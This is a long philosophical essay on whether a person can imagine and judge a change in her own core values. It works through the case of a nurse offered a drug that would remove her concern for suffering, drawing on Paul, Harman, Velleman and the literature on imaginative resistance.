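# Imagining and Judging a Change in One's Own Core Values

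## What it means to judge a change in your own values

People's values change over a lifetime, and sometimes a person can see a change coming and has a say in it. Religious conversion, parenthood, military service and some drugs can all alter someone's values. Philosophers, decision theorists and psychologists have studied how people should decide about such changes, mostly separately. In an ordinary choice, such as between two jobs, a person uses her values to compare the options. Deciding whether to keep her values is more awkward, because she has to use those same values to compare them with others.

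Suppose a doctor offers a nurse a drug that would permanently remove her concern for the suffering of strangers and leave her content. By her current values, refusing the drug is worth 80 and taking it is worth 20. By the values she would have afterward, taking it is worth 90. The difficulty is whether she should give that 90 any weight when she decides today.

The figures come from utility functions. To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, and a utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how strongly an agent wants it. The nurse has one such function now and would have a different one afterwards. Within her present function, 80 is more than 20, so she prefers to refuse. But the numbers alone can't be compared across the two functions, because halving every number in the later one would turn her 90 into 45 without changing any of the later nurse's choices. The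 case stipulates a common scale, which is generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that it remains an open question whether anyone can make such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves.

### Core values, new information and passing moods

A core value is something a person cares about for its own sake. It shapes what she notices, what she counts as a reason and what she treats as an option. For example, a nurse who cares about her patients hears a change in one patient's breathing from across the ward. His pain is reason enough for her to get up, and she does not consider leaving him until morning. A value change is a change in what someone cares about for its own sake, not in her beliefs about how to get it.

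Decision theory draws this line more strictly. A preference is fundamental if the person's other preferences and beliefs neither explain why she holds it nor justify it. Roughly, one can find her fundamental preferences by asking why until she has no further reason to give. The nurse prefers night shifts because fewer staff are on duty and patients wait longer for help. She wants them to wait less because waiting hurts them. If asked why she minds that it hurts them, she has no answer. Fundamental preference change occurs when at least one fundamental preference appears, disappears or reverses.

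The content of a preference does not determine whether it is fundamental. One nurse may want to relieve suffering for its own sake, while another wants to relieve it only because she wants to obey God and believes that God commands it. Some preferences seem to be held both for their own sake and for the sake of something else. The first nurse, for example, may also like the respect that her kindness earns her. Her concern for suffering still counts as a core value if it would survive the loss of that respect.

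New information can change what she wants to do without changing her core values. Suppose the utility of 20 she gives the drug is an average over two forecasts. In one, which she thinks 90 per cent likely, her patients suffer more under a nurse who does not mind, and she gives that outcome 15. In the other, she turns out steadier and makes fewer mistakes, and she gives that outcome 65. The expected utility of the drug is then 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 65 = 20. If she then reads a good trial and decides that the two forecasts are equally likely, the expected utility rises to 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 65 = 40, although she still gives the two outcomes 15 and 65.

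A new means to an old end can look like a more drastic change than this to other people. If she leaves the ward for a job in health policy, her colleagues may think she has stopped caring about patients, even though she took the job because she expects it to spare more people pain. A passing mood is different from both. At the end of a double shift, a man's groaning may not trouble her. But if the doctor offered her the drug at that moment, she would probably still refuse it, and after a night's sleep the groaning would trouble her as before. How strongly she feels a concern on a given night is separate from how much it would take to remove it. A fickle lover has strong desires that change easily, while most people have a weak but very durable preference for $1,010 over $1,000.

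Information can cause a value change without justifying it. A sociable man might lose his taste for company after learning that someone he loves has died, but the death does not show that company is worth less than he thought. So when someone's values change after she learns something, we have to ask whether what she learned bears on what she already wanted.

Much of the recent literature discusses value change under the heading of transformative experience, a term introduced by the philosopher L. A. Paul. An experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes her core preferences. *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul 2014) illustrates the idea with a one-time offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and love it, and they tell you that a mere human cannot know what it is like. Tasting durian for the first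 time is not transformative, because it teaches you a new taste but leaves your core preferences as they were. The nurse's drug clearly changes her core preferences, but whether it also teaches her something she could not have known without it depends on whether she can know beforehand what settled indifference is like. It is therefore better not to treat "value change" and "transformative experience" as synonyms.

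Her case also involves the kind of value whose loss people take most seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Strohminger and Nichols, and later by Molouki and colleagues, in which people regarded moral character and personality as most central to the self. People also judged a change more drastic when it was unwelcome or for the worse. These studies are evidence about what people believe, and they leave open whether the nurse would literally become someone else.

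### The doubt that core values change at all

Some economists would deny that anything fundamental happens to the nurse. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are stable and shared by everyone, so apparent changes of taste must have some other explanation. On their account, even a heroin addict's preferences stay the same as his habit grows. He has always wanted a commodity they call euphoria, and he uses heroin to produce it. Consuming euphoria now means he will need more heroin to produce the same amount later, and because he will still want almost as much euphoria, he takes more and more heroin. They explain fashion in a similar way. People who throw out their shoulder pads still want social distinction, but shoulder pads no longer provide it.

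Someone applying the method to the nurse might say that she has always wanted peace of mind, which she used to produce by helping strangers and could produce more easily with the drug. But she puts the drug at 20. If peace of mind were what she wanted, and she knew what the drug did, she should put it near the top. A defender could add a second commodity, such as the sense of being a caring person, and a third if that failed, but there is little reason to add them except to keep her tastes fixed. The philosopher Richard Bradley has made the same objection to the strategy in general. Also, if preferences are brain states, a drug that alters the brain can presumably alter preferences, and anyone who thinks it never does needs to explain why.

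Bradley also raises a deeper doubt about whether any preferences are fundamental. People don't want wealth or good health where these would arouse murderous envy, and even a liking for chocolate ice cream depends on beliefs. This seems to me to confuse depending on circumstances with resting on some further want. Reasons for wanting things also have to stop somewhere. A finite mind cannot hold an endless chain of them, and if I want wealth for status and status for wealth, I have justified neither. Someone who remains unconvinced can still describe the nurse as having a web of attitudes that the drug alters through her desires rather than her beliefs, and nearly everything about her predicament stays the same.

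Stigler and Becker's argument is still a useful corrective. When someone behaves differently, it is easy to say that her values changed, but often she has only found that an old method no longer works.

### Imagining, predicting and evaluating

To judge the drug, the nurse might try to do three things. First, she might imagine the changed mind from the inside, taking up its point of view rather than picturing herself walking past a man crying out with her present concern intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a relevant distinction of Paul's, between projecting one's current self into a future scene and experiencing that scene with the preferences of the person who will be in it. Second, she might predict what the changed self would feel, do and bring about, which someone can check against what happens. Third, she might evaluate the predicted outcomes, ranking them as better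 or worse by some set of values. In everyday choices people hardly notice that these are separate steps, because picturing a holiday, expecting to enjoy it and ranking it above staying at home feel like a single act. But a person can do any one of the three badly while doing the other two well.

*Preference stability*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a Gandhi who does not want people to be murdered and is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people and more people would die, which he regards as bad. Both his prediction and his evaluation can be sound even if he cannot imagine how wanting to kill feels.

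A person can accurately imagine how a change would feel and still mispredict its effects. Suppose the nurse once spent a week on a sedative that produced exactly the indifference the new drug would bring, so she can recall the feeling accurately. She might still wrongly assume that habit would keep her work as careful as ever. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has an example of how easily details escape us. Most people can picture a giraffe drinking coffee but have never considered that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

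Errors in evaluating a change are the most instructive, because a correct prediction can hide them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the common inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". The inference often works well enough. If you will be glad tomorrow that you stayed in tonight to finish your paper, that is a decent sign that you should stay in. But suppose a drug would lead you to make terrible, harmful choices and keep you happy with them throughout. You could be certain that you would be glad you took it and still have no reason to take it.

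Harman argues that later gladness is an unsafe guide even when it is reasonable. She considers the principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be in no worse a position to know or to evaluate things, then you should have that preference now. Her counterexample is a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive. If the girl conceives now, she will love the child and reasonably not wish the child away. If she waits, she will probably feel the same about a different child. By the principle, she should therefore prefer conceiving now to waiting, and also prefer waiting to conceiving now. Harman's explanation is that the later preference is reasonable because the mother will by then love her child, and at fourteen she does not yet love that child. Beliefs may well be different, since they aim at the truth whenever one holds them, while what it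 is reasonable to prefer can change with one's attachments and character.

Harman extends the point to a case closer to the nurse's. Someone who likes his tendency to challenge authority is considering joining the Army Reserves. He knows that serving would make him more respectful of authority and that he would come to approve of the change. Harman says that knowing this does not give him a good reason to join, though she concedes that her conclusion is less intuitive here than in the fourteen-year-old's case.

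So the nurse needs a further step to get from "I would be content" to "I should take it." Can she dismiss the 90 altogether because the drug would make her a worse judge of what matters? Judged by her present values, it clearly would, because she would no longer see something important, but her later values would count the same change as getting rid of a distraction.

### Two claims about the nurse's verdict

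That exchange suggests the sceptical claim that any verdict on a changed self only repeats one's present values. The nurse rates the drug 20 because she cares about strangers' suffering, and the drug would stop her caring about it. Her later self would rate it 90 for the same kind of reason. Asking people who have already changed does not help, because their preferences have changed too, as Paul observes of the vampires. And if we also cannot imagine a mind with different core values, then the nurse is giving a low rating to something she has never properly understood.

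The rival claim is that she can still assess the consequences of losing a value. How long a patient waits in pain for someone to come is a fact about the ward that does not depend on which nurse we ask. Several replies to Paul argue similarly about parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that prospective parents can foresee losing sleep and money, and that many already know what that is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience. Nobody can describe the experience, but it is still rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, holds that even if motherhood were impossible to imagine beforehand, a woman could choose rationally by relying on testimony about its value. She considers the worry that this testimony is unreliable because parents may be basing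 it on their gladness that their children exist.

Sarah Moss has pointed out another weakness of testimony. If half of all women call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, then a woman who cannot tell whether she will decline one does not know that her own chance is a half. The nurse would face the same problem with a report that most people who take the drug go on working competently, if she suspects that her own competence depended more on caring than other people's does.

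According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul responds to the mystery box by saying that someone who relies on it is no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like, and that such a personal choice should rest on values the chooser has assigned for herself. I think this response has some force for parenthood but not much for the nurse. She mainly stands to lose her patients' comfort, and Paul accepts that when the stakes are moral, it can be appropriate to choose without considering what the outcome would be like to live through.

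The sceptical claim is too strong. The nurse's figure for the drug went from 20 to 40 when she read the trial, although her values had not changed, so the figure cannot merely repeat those values. A verdict combines values with a forecast, and forecasts can be better or worse. The sceptic is right, though, that better forecasts do not settle the matter. The nurse before the drug and the nurse after it could agree on every fact about the ward and still disagree about whether the patients' waiting mattered. The 15, the 65 and the 80 in her calculation all came from the nurse as she is now, and no trial could have supplied them.

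## Why other core values are hard to imagine from the inside

If the nurse tries to picture herself on the drug, she will probably picture a night shift. A man in the end bed groans, she stays at the desk, and she feels ashamed of staying there. But she has imagined her present self behaving badly. The nurse she would become would feel no shame and nothing much about the man, and might well be enjoying her tea.

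She could notice the mistake and try again without the shame. Several philosophers have given reasons to think that the second attempt would go wrong too, and their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Core values do most of their work in the background, and a person seldom thinks about them while they do it.
2. To imagine another mind from the inside, a person has to use her own dispositions, because she has no others to use.
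3. So if the other mind has different core values, she will come up with her own reactions unless she corrects for the difference.
4. To correct for the difference she has to keep it in mind, and the person she is imagining does not have it in mind.
5. So even her corrected picture differs from the mind she is trying to picture, and it differs where the values do.

The steps come from different authors, and some have better support than others.

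### Imagining being Napoleon

The philosopher Bernard Williams described imagining being Napoleon at Austerlitz. One pictures the desolate field through Napoleon's eyes, with a vague sense of being short and of having a hand inside one's tunic. Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, points out that he himself does not appear in this daydream. He is imagining the battlefield as Napoleon experienced it, not an American philosopher who has turned into Napoleon, and any "I" in the daydream refers to Napoleon. Velleman therefore says that such an image has two subjects: the actual subject, who is doing the imagining, and the notional subject, whose experience the image is supposed to copy.

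Napoleon is the notional subject of the daydream only because the imaginer put him there, whereas the subject of a memory is fixed by the experience it came from. Suppose Velleman remembers looking out over a bleak field, and the memory comes from a re-enacted battle he watched on Breed's Hill in 1976. The "I" in that memory is whoever stood on Breed's Hill, and Velleman does not have to decide who that was. If he came to believe that he had inherited the memory from Napoleon, he would be wrong. A daydream about Austerlitz comes from no such experience, so Velleman has to think of Napoleon by name and stipulate that the view is Napoleon's before he can think "I have conquered". For this reason, he holds that he is only pretending to think of Napoleon as "me".

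Velleman writes about whose point of view a person imagines, not about imagining different values, but two of his observations apply here too. First, someone who imagines being Napoleon has to tell themselves that they are Napoleon, which Napoleon never had to do. Second, this instruction only changes whom "I" refers to, and the imaginer has to supply everything else. Williams says that the inner monologue will follow "whatever knowledge or illusions I possess about Napoleon". For example, a gentle person who imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz may well feel sick at the sight of the battlefield.

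This helps to explain why some philosophers find the exercise straightforward. *How Much of Your Self Do You Need to Imagine Being Someone Else?* (2024) begins by calling it "relatively easy" to imagine being someone else from the inside, and says the difficulty lies in analysing what people mean when they report having done it. But someone can easily imagine being at Napoleon's vantage point and still get his ambitions completely wrong.

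In one respect the nurse is better off than somebody daydreaming about Napoleon. Velleman thinks that people often anticipate their own futures without having to stipulate who the future person is. When the nurse decides to ring her sister on Sunday, she simply leaves the intention for whoever will have it on Sunday. She can also picture a future event as one she will experience while remembering this very picture. The nurse on the drug would presumably remember having wondered about it beforehand, so on Velleman's account she would be a real future self. But the nurse can't learn from this what her future self would care about. Velleman compares anticipation to a window that one can climb through, and he warns in a footnote that the view from this side may not match what one finds on the other.

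### Character in the background

The step about correction draws most on Peter Goldie's essay "Anti-Empathy" (2011), which attacks the ambition to imagine being another person. That ambition goes back at least to Adam Smith. Bailey's *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination* (2022) recounts what Smith wrote in 1759 about sharing the grief of a man who has lost his only son. Smith asks what he would suffer if he really were the bereaved man, with that man's character as well as his circumstances, rather than what he would suffer if he kept his own character and profession and had a son who died. The nurse who pictures herself ashamed at the desk imagines a change only in her circumstances.

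Goldie thought that any deliberate attempt to take on another person's character in this way must fail, because a person's character normally works in the background of their thinking. When a kind man sees a woman drop her shopping, he thinks about the shopping, not about his own kindness. Someone less kind who tries to imagine being him has to keep reminding himself that he is now a kind person. He ends up imagining a man who tries to live up to a description of himself, reasoning that since he is kind, he had better help.

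The nurse has the same problem in reverse. On the drug, she would fill in a chart without reflecting on how little the man's pain mattered. To imagine this, she has to hold back the concern she already feels, which she can't do without attending to his groan. So she imagines ignoring him, which takes effort she would not need to make on the drug.

Bailey does not rely on Goldie's argument because she thinks it depends on an idiosyncratic view of self-consciousness. One doubtful assumption in the argument is that a person must keep a correction in mind for as long as she is using it. Someone driving abroad, on the unfamiliar side of the road, may repeat the rule to herself on the first day but have stopped by the end of the week. Perhaps the nurse could likewise practise imagining indifference until she no longer needed reminding. But the indifference would then be guiding what she noticed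 and felt, and it is unclear whether she would still be merely imagining it.

Bailey's account of why people differ adds detail to the second step. She calls a person's standing way of responding emotionally to the world a "sensibility", and she thinks it works in two ways. It directs attention, so a timid person is always picking out shadows and sharp edges that a braver one would miss. It also governs how things strike a person once she has noticed them. One person may find the gaps in a rope bridge terrifying while another finds the same gaps enticing.

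The nurse therefore has two corrections to make, and she could easily overlook the one about what she would notice. On the drug, she might miss the change in breathing that she now hears from across the ward. It is hard to imagine not noticing a particular sound, because specifying the sound puts it into the imagined scene.

Sofroni (2025) argues that people's dispositions limit their empathy, so the more virtuous people are, the less they can empathise with people who are not. For example, to empathise with a friend who is afraid of mice, one has to imagine a mouse as dangerous and respond with imagined fear. Sofroni claims that a brave person's bravery prevents her from doing this. If Sofroni were right, the kindest nurses would be the worst at imagining what the drug would do to them.

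Justin D'Arms, whom Bailey quotes, makes a more cautious claim. Suppose a thick-skinned man who laughs easily wants to simulate the reactions of someone who is touchy and seldom amused. He may be able to predict that the other man will dislike a certain joke, but D'Arms doubts that he can become irritated by it, even in imagination, if he finds it funny and harmless. Experiments on immoral fiction bear on the related question of how far such failures of imagination come from inability rather than unwillingness.

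### What Paul borrows from Jackson's Mary

Paul reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which starts with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but Paul's argument does not need physicalism to be false. In *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*, Paul suggests that Mary may have known the relevant facts all along under a scientific description, and that seeing red presents the same facts to her in a new way. Other philosophers, following David Lewis, say that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red things. On either account, reading could not have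 given her what she gains by seeing red.

The vampire case has the same structure. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the friends who recommend the change also assure you that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, so the decision doesn't involve murder. Paul argues that you can't choose by comparing what the two lives would be like to live, because you know what your present life is like but, like Mary in her room, you don't know what the other one is like.

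Paul's main example from real life is parenthood. Before her first child arrives, a woman does not know what it will be like to be attached to that child. Because this attachment is what will rearrange the things she cares about, Paul argues, she also doesn't know how her preferences will change.

Mary is a better model for the parent than for the nurse. Mary has never seen red, just as the future parent has never loved a child of her own. The nurse, by contrast, already has a concern that she would need to leave out, and nothing in Jackson's story suggests that leaving something out is impossible. As far as the story goes, Mary also has the same core values after she leaves the room. The claim that the nurse would find other core values hard to imagine therefore has to rest mostly on the argument about background values.

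Paul's account of what it involves to take up a future self's perspective is also relevant to the nurse. *The Subjectively Enduring Self* (Paul, 2016) compares it to a video game in which the player sees the action through her character's eyes, while a small map in the corner shows the same character from above as a moving dot. People can think about their future selves in either way. They tend to see the next half-minute through their own eyes and to picture the distant future from outside, as they might picture somebody else's. Paul also cites work on the past by Pronin and Ross, in which even a day's distance shifted people towards the outside view.

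She regards seeing the future through one's own eyes as a kind of empathy with oneself, and she distinguishes two kinds. With affective empathy, you know only how you will feel, while with cognitive empathy you can also represent how things will look to you then, with the thoughts and reasons you will have. The nurse can manage the affective kind, because the doctor has told her that she would be content and she knows what contentment feels like. But she can't easily represent how a groaning man looks to someone who is content to leave him groaning.

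Paul says that cognitive empathy works by projecting one's present perspective forward and adjusting it for changes in one's circumstances and mental states. Over half a minute, there is little to adjust. But this method runs into difficulty when a core value is going to change, because the perspective the nurse is projecting is itself what needs adjusting, and she has no other perspective from which to do it. Paul calls someone who cannot empathize with her future self in this way "future-blocked".

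### How far imagination can stretch

Many of Paul's critics reply that people have more relevant experience to draw on than she allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harman's suggestion that someone can learn about parenthood by raising a much younger sibling or by watching a close friend become a parent. Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about babysitting and raising a cat.

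Someone who has brought up her brother knows from the inside what it is like to have a child depend on her, while someone who has watched a friend raise a child knows what parents do and what they say about it. If the nurse watched a colleague take the drug, she could learn a great deal about how the colleague now treated her patients, perhaps enough for a good forecast, but she might still have no idea how the ward looked to her colleague.

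Amy Kind replies that people can imagine an unfamiliar experience from the inside by combining and adjusting familiar ones, which she calls scaffolding. A person who has never tasted a certain fruit can combine some of a strawberry's tartness with some of a banana's sweetness and get a fair idea of its taste. Similarly, someone with a good imagination might start with an evening of babysitting and gradually work up to imagining having a child of her own. Some experiences take much more scaffolding than others, and some people are better at it, but Kind sees no point at which imagination has to stop.

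Nomy Arpaly is less impressed by human imagination, but she also finds nothing mysterious in its failures. She argues that people fail to imagine transformative experiences because they are bad at imagining things in general. They miss details, as with the giraffe's coffee, and they overestimate how well they have imagined something, which makes them slow to accept better evidence. She mentions families who do not believe what a depressed relative tells them. A father might try to imagine his daughter's depression by picturing himself on a bad day, and conclude that she could get up if she tried. On Arpaly's view, he could in principle understand her, but he has imagined her depression poorly and should have listened to her.

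Paul can answer Harman that if her earlier experiences were similar enough to parenthood, then she already knew what parenthood was like, and becoming a parent was not transformative for her because the transformation had happened earlier. This answer is consistent, and it fits the idea that an experience can be transformative for one person and not for another. But it makes the theory harder to use. A woman who brought up her brother can't tell whether Paul's problem applies to her just from the fact that she is thinking of having a child. That depends on whether bringing him up was similar enough to parenthood, and she would apparently have to become a parent to find out.

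Bailey has a better objection to scaffolding, at least where values are concerned. Julia Langkau had proposed that someone who doesn't care for hockey could imagine loving it by drawing on her own love of the summer Olympics. In Bailey's version of the example, the hockey fan is pugnacious and loves the shoving and slamming. The other person is a meek aesthete whose favourite Olympic sport is rhythmic gymnastics, which she admires for its delicacy. She can borrow the adrenaline and the giddy feeling in her chest, but she finds no elegance in hockey to admire. Strawberry and banana combine easily, but her admiration for delicacy doesn't combine with the sight of one player slamming another into the boards. She might admire hockey if she imagined the players stopping to wave a ribbon, but the fan would be appalled by that version of the game.

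The nurse has the same problem if she tries to imagine being indifferent to the man's pain by recalling how calm she feels on a quiet evening at home. She is calm there because nobody is in pain. To feel the same calm on the ward, she would have to imagine that the man was comfortable, and then she would no longer be imagining indifference to his pain.

Bailey is not a pessimist, however, because she thinks most people have more than one sensibility, even if one usually dominates. A brave woman may hear danger in every creak just after a stranger has threatened her, and a solemn woman may become playful among old friends. The first case counts against Sofroni's claim about the brave, because someone can be brave on the whole and still have been frightened of small things.

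Fiction can also cause such shifts. When Flaubert describes the ball in *Madame Bovary*, he lists the truffles and the candlelight on the silver in such detail that the reader has to notice what Emma notices. Someone who would normally prefer a good bowl of onion soup may be dazzled. Bailey interprets this to mean that the reader has really taken on another way of responding for a while, and that only the ball is imaginary. But the reader must already have some taste for luxury. Someone with none could take in every detail and see only folly. People also can't make the shift simply by deciding to, any more than they can decide to be cheerful.

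At most, the five-step argument shows that the nurse cannot imagine the changed mind exactly. This isn't very alarming, because she can't imagine tomorrow's shift exactly either. The argument doesn't establish how large the mismatch has to be, so it doesn't rule out a useful approximation. Empathy as philosophers commonly define it doesn't require a perfect copy either. *Empathy for the devil* (2011) holds that one person empathises with another's state of mind if she has a representation of it that shares its emotional tone and perspective, though it concedes that this definition is not completely sharp.

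Bykvist (2015) defends approximation in a review of Paul's book. He argues that to judge a future experience, you need to know what it will be like only in the respects that affect its value, and you may have experienced those already. Someone who has gone without sleep and been devoted to a vulnerable person may know enough about parenthood to assess it roughly. Paul allows in the book's afterword that only some features of an experience may matter to its value, and Bykvist wonders how much of her original argument remains.

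His point needs care when a core value changes, because which respects matter depends partly on what a person values. The nurse wants to know what it would be like to hear a man groan and not mind, but her later self might say the important thing was how well she slept. The nurse's approximation could be good enough for her own purposes and still leave out most of what her later self would appreciate.

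Some evidence also suggests that the difficulty of imagining does less harm than one might expect. Villiger (2024), a survey of the debate, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That is reassuring about Paul's affective kind of empathy. But it doesn't show whether they could also imagine how the world would look to them afterwards, since someone can correctly predict that she will be content without having any idea what she will be content about.

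### Losing a value and gaining one

Unlike Mary, who had never seen red, the nurse has sometimes not cared. At the end of a double shift or in a temper, she has heard a patient call out and felt nothing. This suggests that losing a value is easier to imagine than gaining one. A man who has never minded the suffering of strangers might be offered a drug that would make him mind. He could try to imagine the change by scaling up his concern for his dog. But he cares about the dog because it is his, and strangers are not his, so he is in much the same position as the gymnastics enthusiast at the hockey match.

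Losing a concern may be harder to imagine than this contrast suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats losing a sense as no easier to imagine than gaining one, and says that people who have always been able to see can't appreciate what it is like to be blind. Closing one's eyes is a poor guide, because a sighted person with her eyes shut misses what she can't see and knows that she can open them again. The nurse's exhaustion may mislead her in a similar way. When she is that tired, the groaning irritates her, probably because part of her still thinks that she should get up, and in the morning she may apologise to the man. Anger and apathy also differ from the drug's effect. Anger usually removes her concern for one patient, for a reason, and leaves her concern for the others in place. Apathy also takes away her enjoyment of her tea. The drug would permanently remove a single concern and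 leave her rested and cheerful.

Her memory of those nights is not entirely reliable either. She looks back on them with her concern restored, so she will probably remember them as lapses. People can't always get back into a state of mind they were once in. Most people who believed in Father Christmas as children can't recall what it was like to believe in him, and are amazed that they did. On Paul's account of memory, we should expect something like this, because a person comes to see her earlier selves from the outside as her perspective changes.

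The nurse may find it easier to imagine the drug's effect by thinking of an unconcern she doesn't consider a lapse. On any evening at home, she knows that somewhere in the city a man is in pain and nobody is coming to help him. She makes her tea anyway, though she isn't too tired to care and isn't suppressing anything. This is closer to the drug's effect than anything she has felt at the end of a double shift, because it is a settled indifference to real suffering and she feels no shame about it.

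This is still only an approximation, because if she could hear the man, she would go to him, and the drug would take away that response. But it lets her correct her original picture. In the corrected version, the man in the end bed groans, and she hears him roughly as she now hears an ambulance passing under her window on its way to somebody else.

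## What readers' resistance to immoral fiction shows

The nurse may also picture the drug badly because she doesn't want to try. Someone who cares about suffering might be reluctant to imagine not caring about it. If so, she is partly refusing to imagine it, and she could reconsider. Philosophers of fiction have debated a similar question since the 1990s, because readers who accept time travel in a story tend to balk when the narrator says that a plainly wrong act was right. They call this imaginative resistance, and they disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine that the act was right.

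The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the observation that readers resist immoral fiction to an essay on taste that David Hume published in 1757. Hume didn't mind reading about princesses who fetched their own water from the spring. But when a poet described vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval, he wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." He gives both modern explanations, that readers can't share such sentiments and that they won't, without choosing between them.

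Richard Moran named the phenomenon in 1994 and illustrated it with a variation on *Macbeth*. If the play said that Duncan had survived, the audience would accept it. They would find it much harder to accept that Duncan's murder, happening exactly as Shakespeare has it, was unfortunate only because it interfered with Macbeth's sleep. Kendall Walton took up the problem in the same year, and Tamar Szabó Gendler's 2000 paper made it widely known.

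### Why "Craig did the right thing" is puzzling

The standard example comes from Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. Craig sees that they are holding up traffic, takes a gun out of his glovebox and shoots them. The narrator adds that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere out of everyone's way. Readers tend to reject that moral claim, though few would object if the story said that Craig had arrived by time machine.

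Liao and Gendler, in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, separate several puzzles about the narrator's last remark. One is why readers have trouble imagining that the shooting was right. Another is why the narrator can't make it right just by saying so, when he can make almost anything else in his story true that way. A third is why the remark is jarring. Gendler describes this effect as a "doubling of the narrator," in which readers stop taking the narration as a report of what happened and start hearing a person with opinions, to whom they want to reply, "That's what you think."

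A reader can imagine a claim or accept it as true in a story without doing both. Someone who reads a plot summary of *Oedipus* to settle an argument accepts that Oedipus discovers who his mother is, but may imagine nothing. Someone absorbed in the play may imagine that he never finds out, without taking this to be what happens. The nurse's problem is with imagining what it would be like not to mind the man's groaning. To imagine this, she needn't decide whether the drug would make it right to ignore him.

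Readers also resist some claims that are not about morals. In *The Evaluative Character of Imaginative Resistance*, Stokes (2006) describes Alvin, a time-traveller nearly 250 years old who owns a talking pig. Alvin has skin the colour of hard-boiled egg yolk and eleven teeth, all black. Readers accept all of this but resist the further claim that Alvin is very handsome.

### Can't imagine, or won't

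Walton suspects that readers can't imagine what the narrator wants them to. Whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, such as what it does to people, and he thinks readers can't imagine that dependence working differently from how they believe it works. Weatherson generalizes this idea. Once a narrator has told us about the argument, the traffic and the gun, he can't also decide whether the shooting was right, just as he couldn't describe an ordinary knife and then declare it a television. Stephen Yablo appeals to readers' reactions. He holds that some concepts apply to whatever strikes us, as we actually are, in a certain way, regardless of how the narrator says we ought to react.

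On Walton's and Weatherson's accounts, the nurse has little to worry about. Walton accepts that a story can contain people who sincerely believe that a wicked act is right, and the nurse only has to imagine a person. Yablo's account raises more of a problem for her, because if she too goes by how things strike her now, the groan will still strike her as a call for help. Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin suggest that this may happen because one mental system takes in what the narrator says while another independently judges the facts of the scene morally, and readers get stuck when the two conflict. If they are right, the nurse can tell herself not to mind, but her moral judgement will still respond to the groaning man.

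Gendler doubts that readers resist because they are unable to imagine what the story asks them to, since she thinks they can imagine even contradictions. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and argued that readers can imagine this by attending to different parts at different times. On her account, readers resist the verdict on Craig because they routinely carry ideas from fiction into life. Someone reading a realistic hospital novel may come away believing its claims about thyroid disease. When a narrator endorses a murder, readers feel that he is offering them a way of looking at the actual world, and they don't want to adopt it. Gendler later gave this reluctance a smaller role in her explanation.

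The nurse's difficulty would then be partly self-protection. She might be able to imagine indifference quite well but not want to risk bringing any of it to work.

Franzén raises a good objection to Gendler's original explanation in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*. People disagree about whether a person is a soul or a living body, and the right answer, whatever it is, presumably holds in every possible world, as moral truths are supposed to. If Gendler's explanation were right, readers who think that people are bodies should resist Dante's *Inferno*, but they don't. Franzén also gives an example that counts against some explanations by inability. Most readers today would resist a novel that declared the struggle against apartheid to be wrong, although plenty of people have believed that. A historian of apartheid could understand the belief perfectly well and still not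 accept it as true in the novel.

Emine Hande Tuna has recently argued that the two sides are explaining different things. One explains why readers can't fit the deviant claim together with everything else in the story, and the other explains why they are unwilling to imagine it on its own. The nurse's case might divide similarly. She could perhaps imagine one minute at the desk if she were willing, but she might be unable to imagine a whole career on the drug, with its friendships and funerals, however willing she was.

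### Trying on an attitude

Moran distinguishes two activities that are both called imagining. In hypothetical imagining, a person assumes that something is true and works out what follows. In dramatic imagining, she tries on an attitude, rather as an actor rehearses a part. Anybody can assume that Craig was right and conclude that he may shoot the next couple who stop in the fast lane. It is much harder to picture the two bodies and feel that the matter has been dealt with. Moran thinks readers fail in both ways, because the narrator's verdict doesn't fit the rest of the story and because the attitude is alien to them. The nurse's case is consistent, since the drug removes a concern and she stays at the desk. Her difficulty is therefore only with dramatic imagining. She can assume that she no longer cares, and reason from there, as well as anyone.

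Stokes tries to explain why some attitudes are hard to try on. He follows David Lewis in holding that to value something is to want to want it. Bob, for example, wants a box of jelly doughnuts every evening but wishes he didn't, so on this view he doesn't value them. A reader who is told that a killing was good therefore has to imagine wanting to want such things. Stokes compares a person's values to a nightclub doorman who sometimes lets in a stray desire but is very strict about new values. Readers can still try on many foreign outlooks, such as Dimitri Karamazov's, and fail only when an outlook conflicts too much with their own values.

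This suggests that the nurse may find it easier to imagine being content at the desk than to imagine approving of that contentment. To imagine staying there, she has to leave out a desire to get up. But her later self would also rate the drug at 90, so she would be glad not to want to get up, and the nurse would resist imagining that gladness.

### Taking one's feelings into the story

Franzén's own explanation of why the narrator can't make the shooting right starts with Hume's observation that people entering a story suspend many of their beliefs but keep their feelings. For example, readers will believe in hobbits while they read, but those who disapprove of infanticide will still disapprove of it. Franzén adds a theory he calls sensibilism, according to which people's feelings about things determine whether those things are right, cruel or beautiful.

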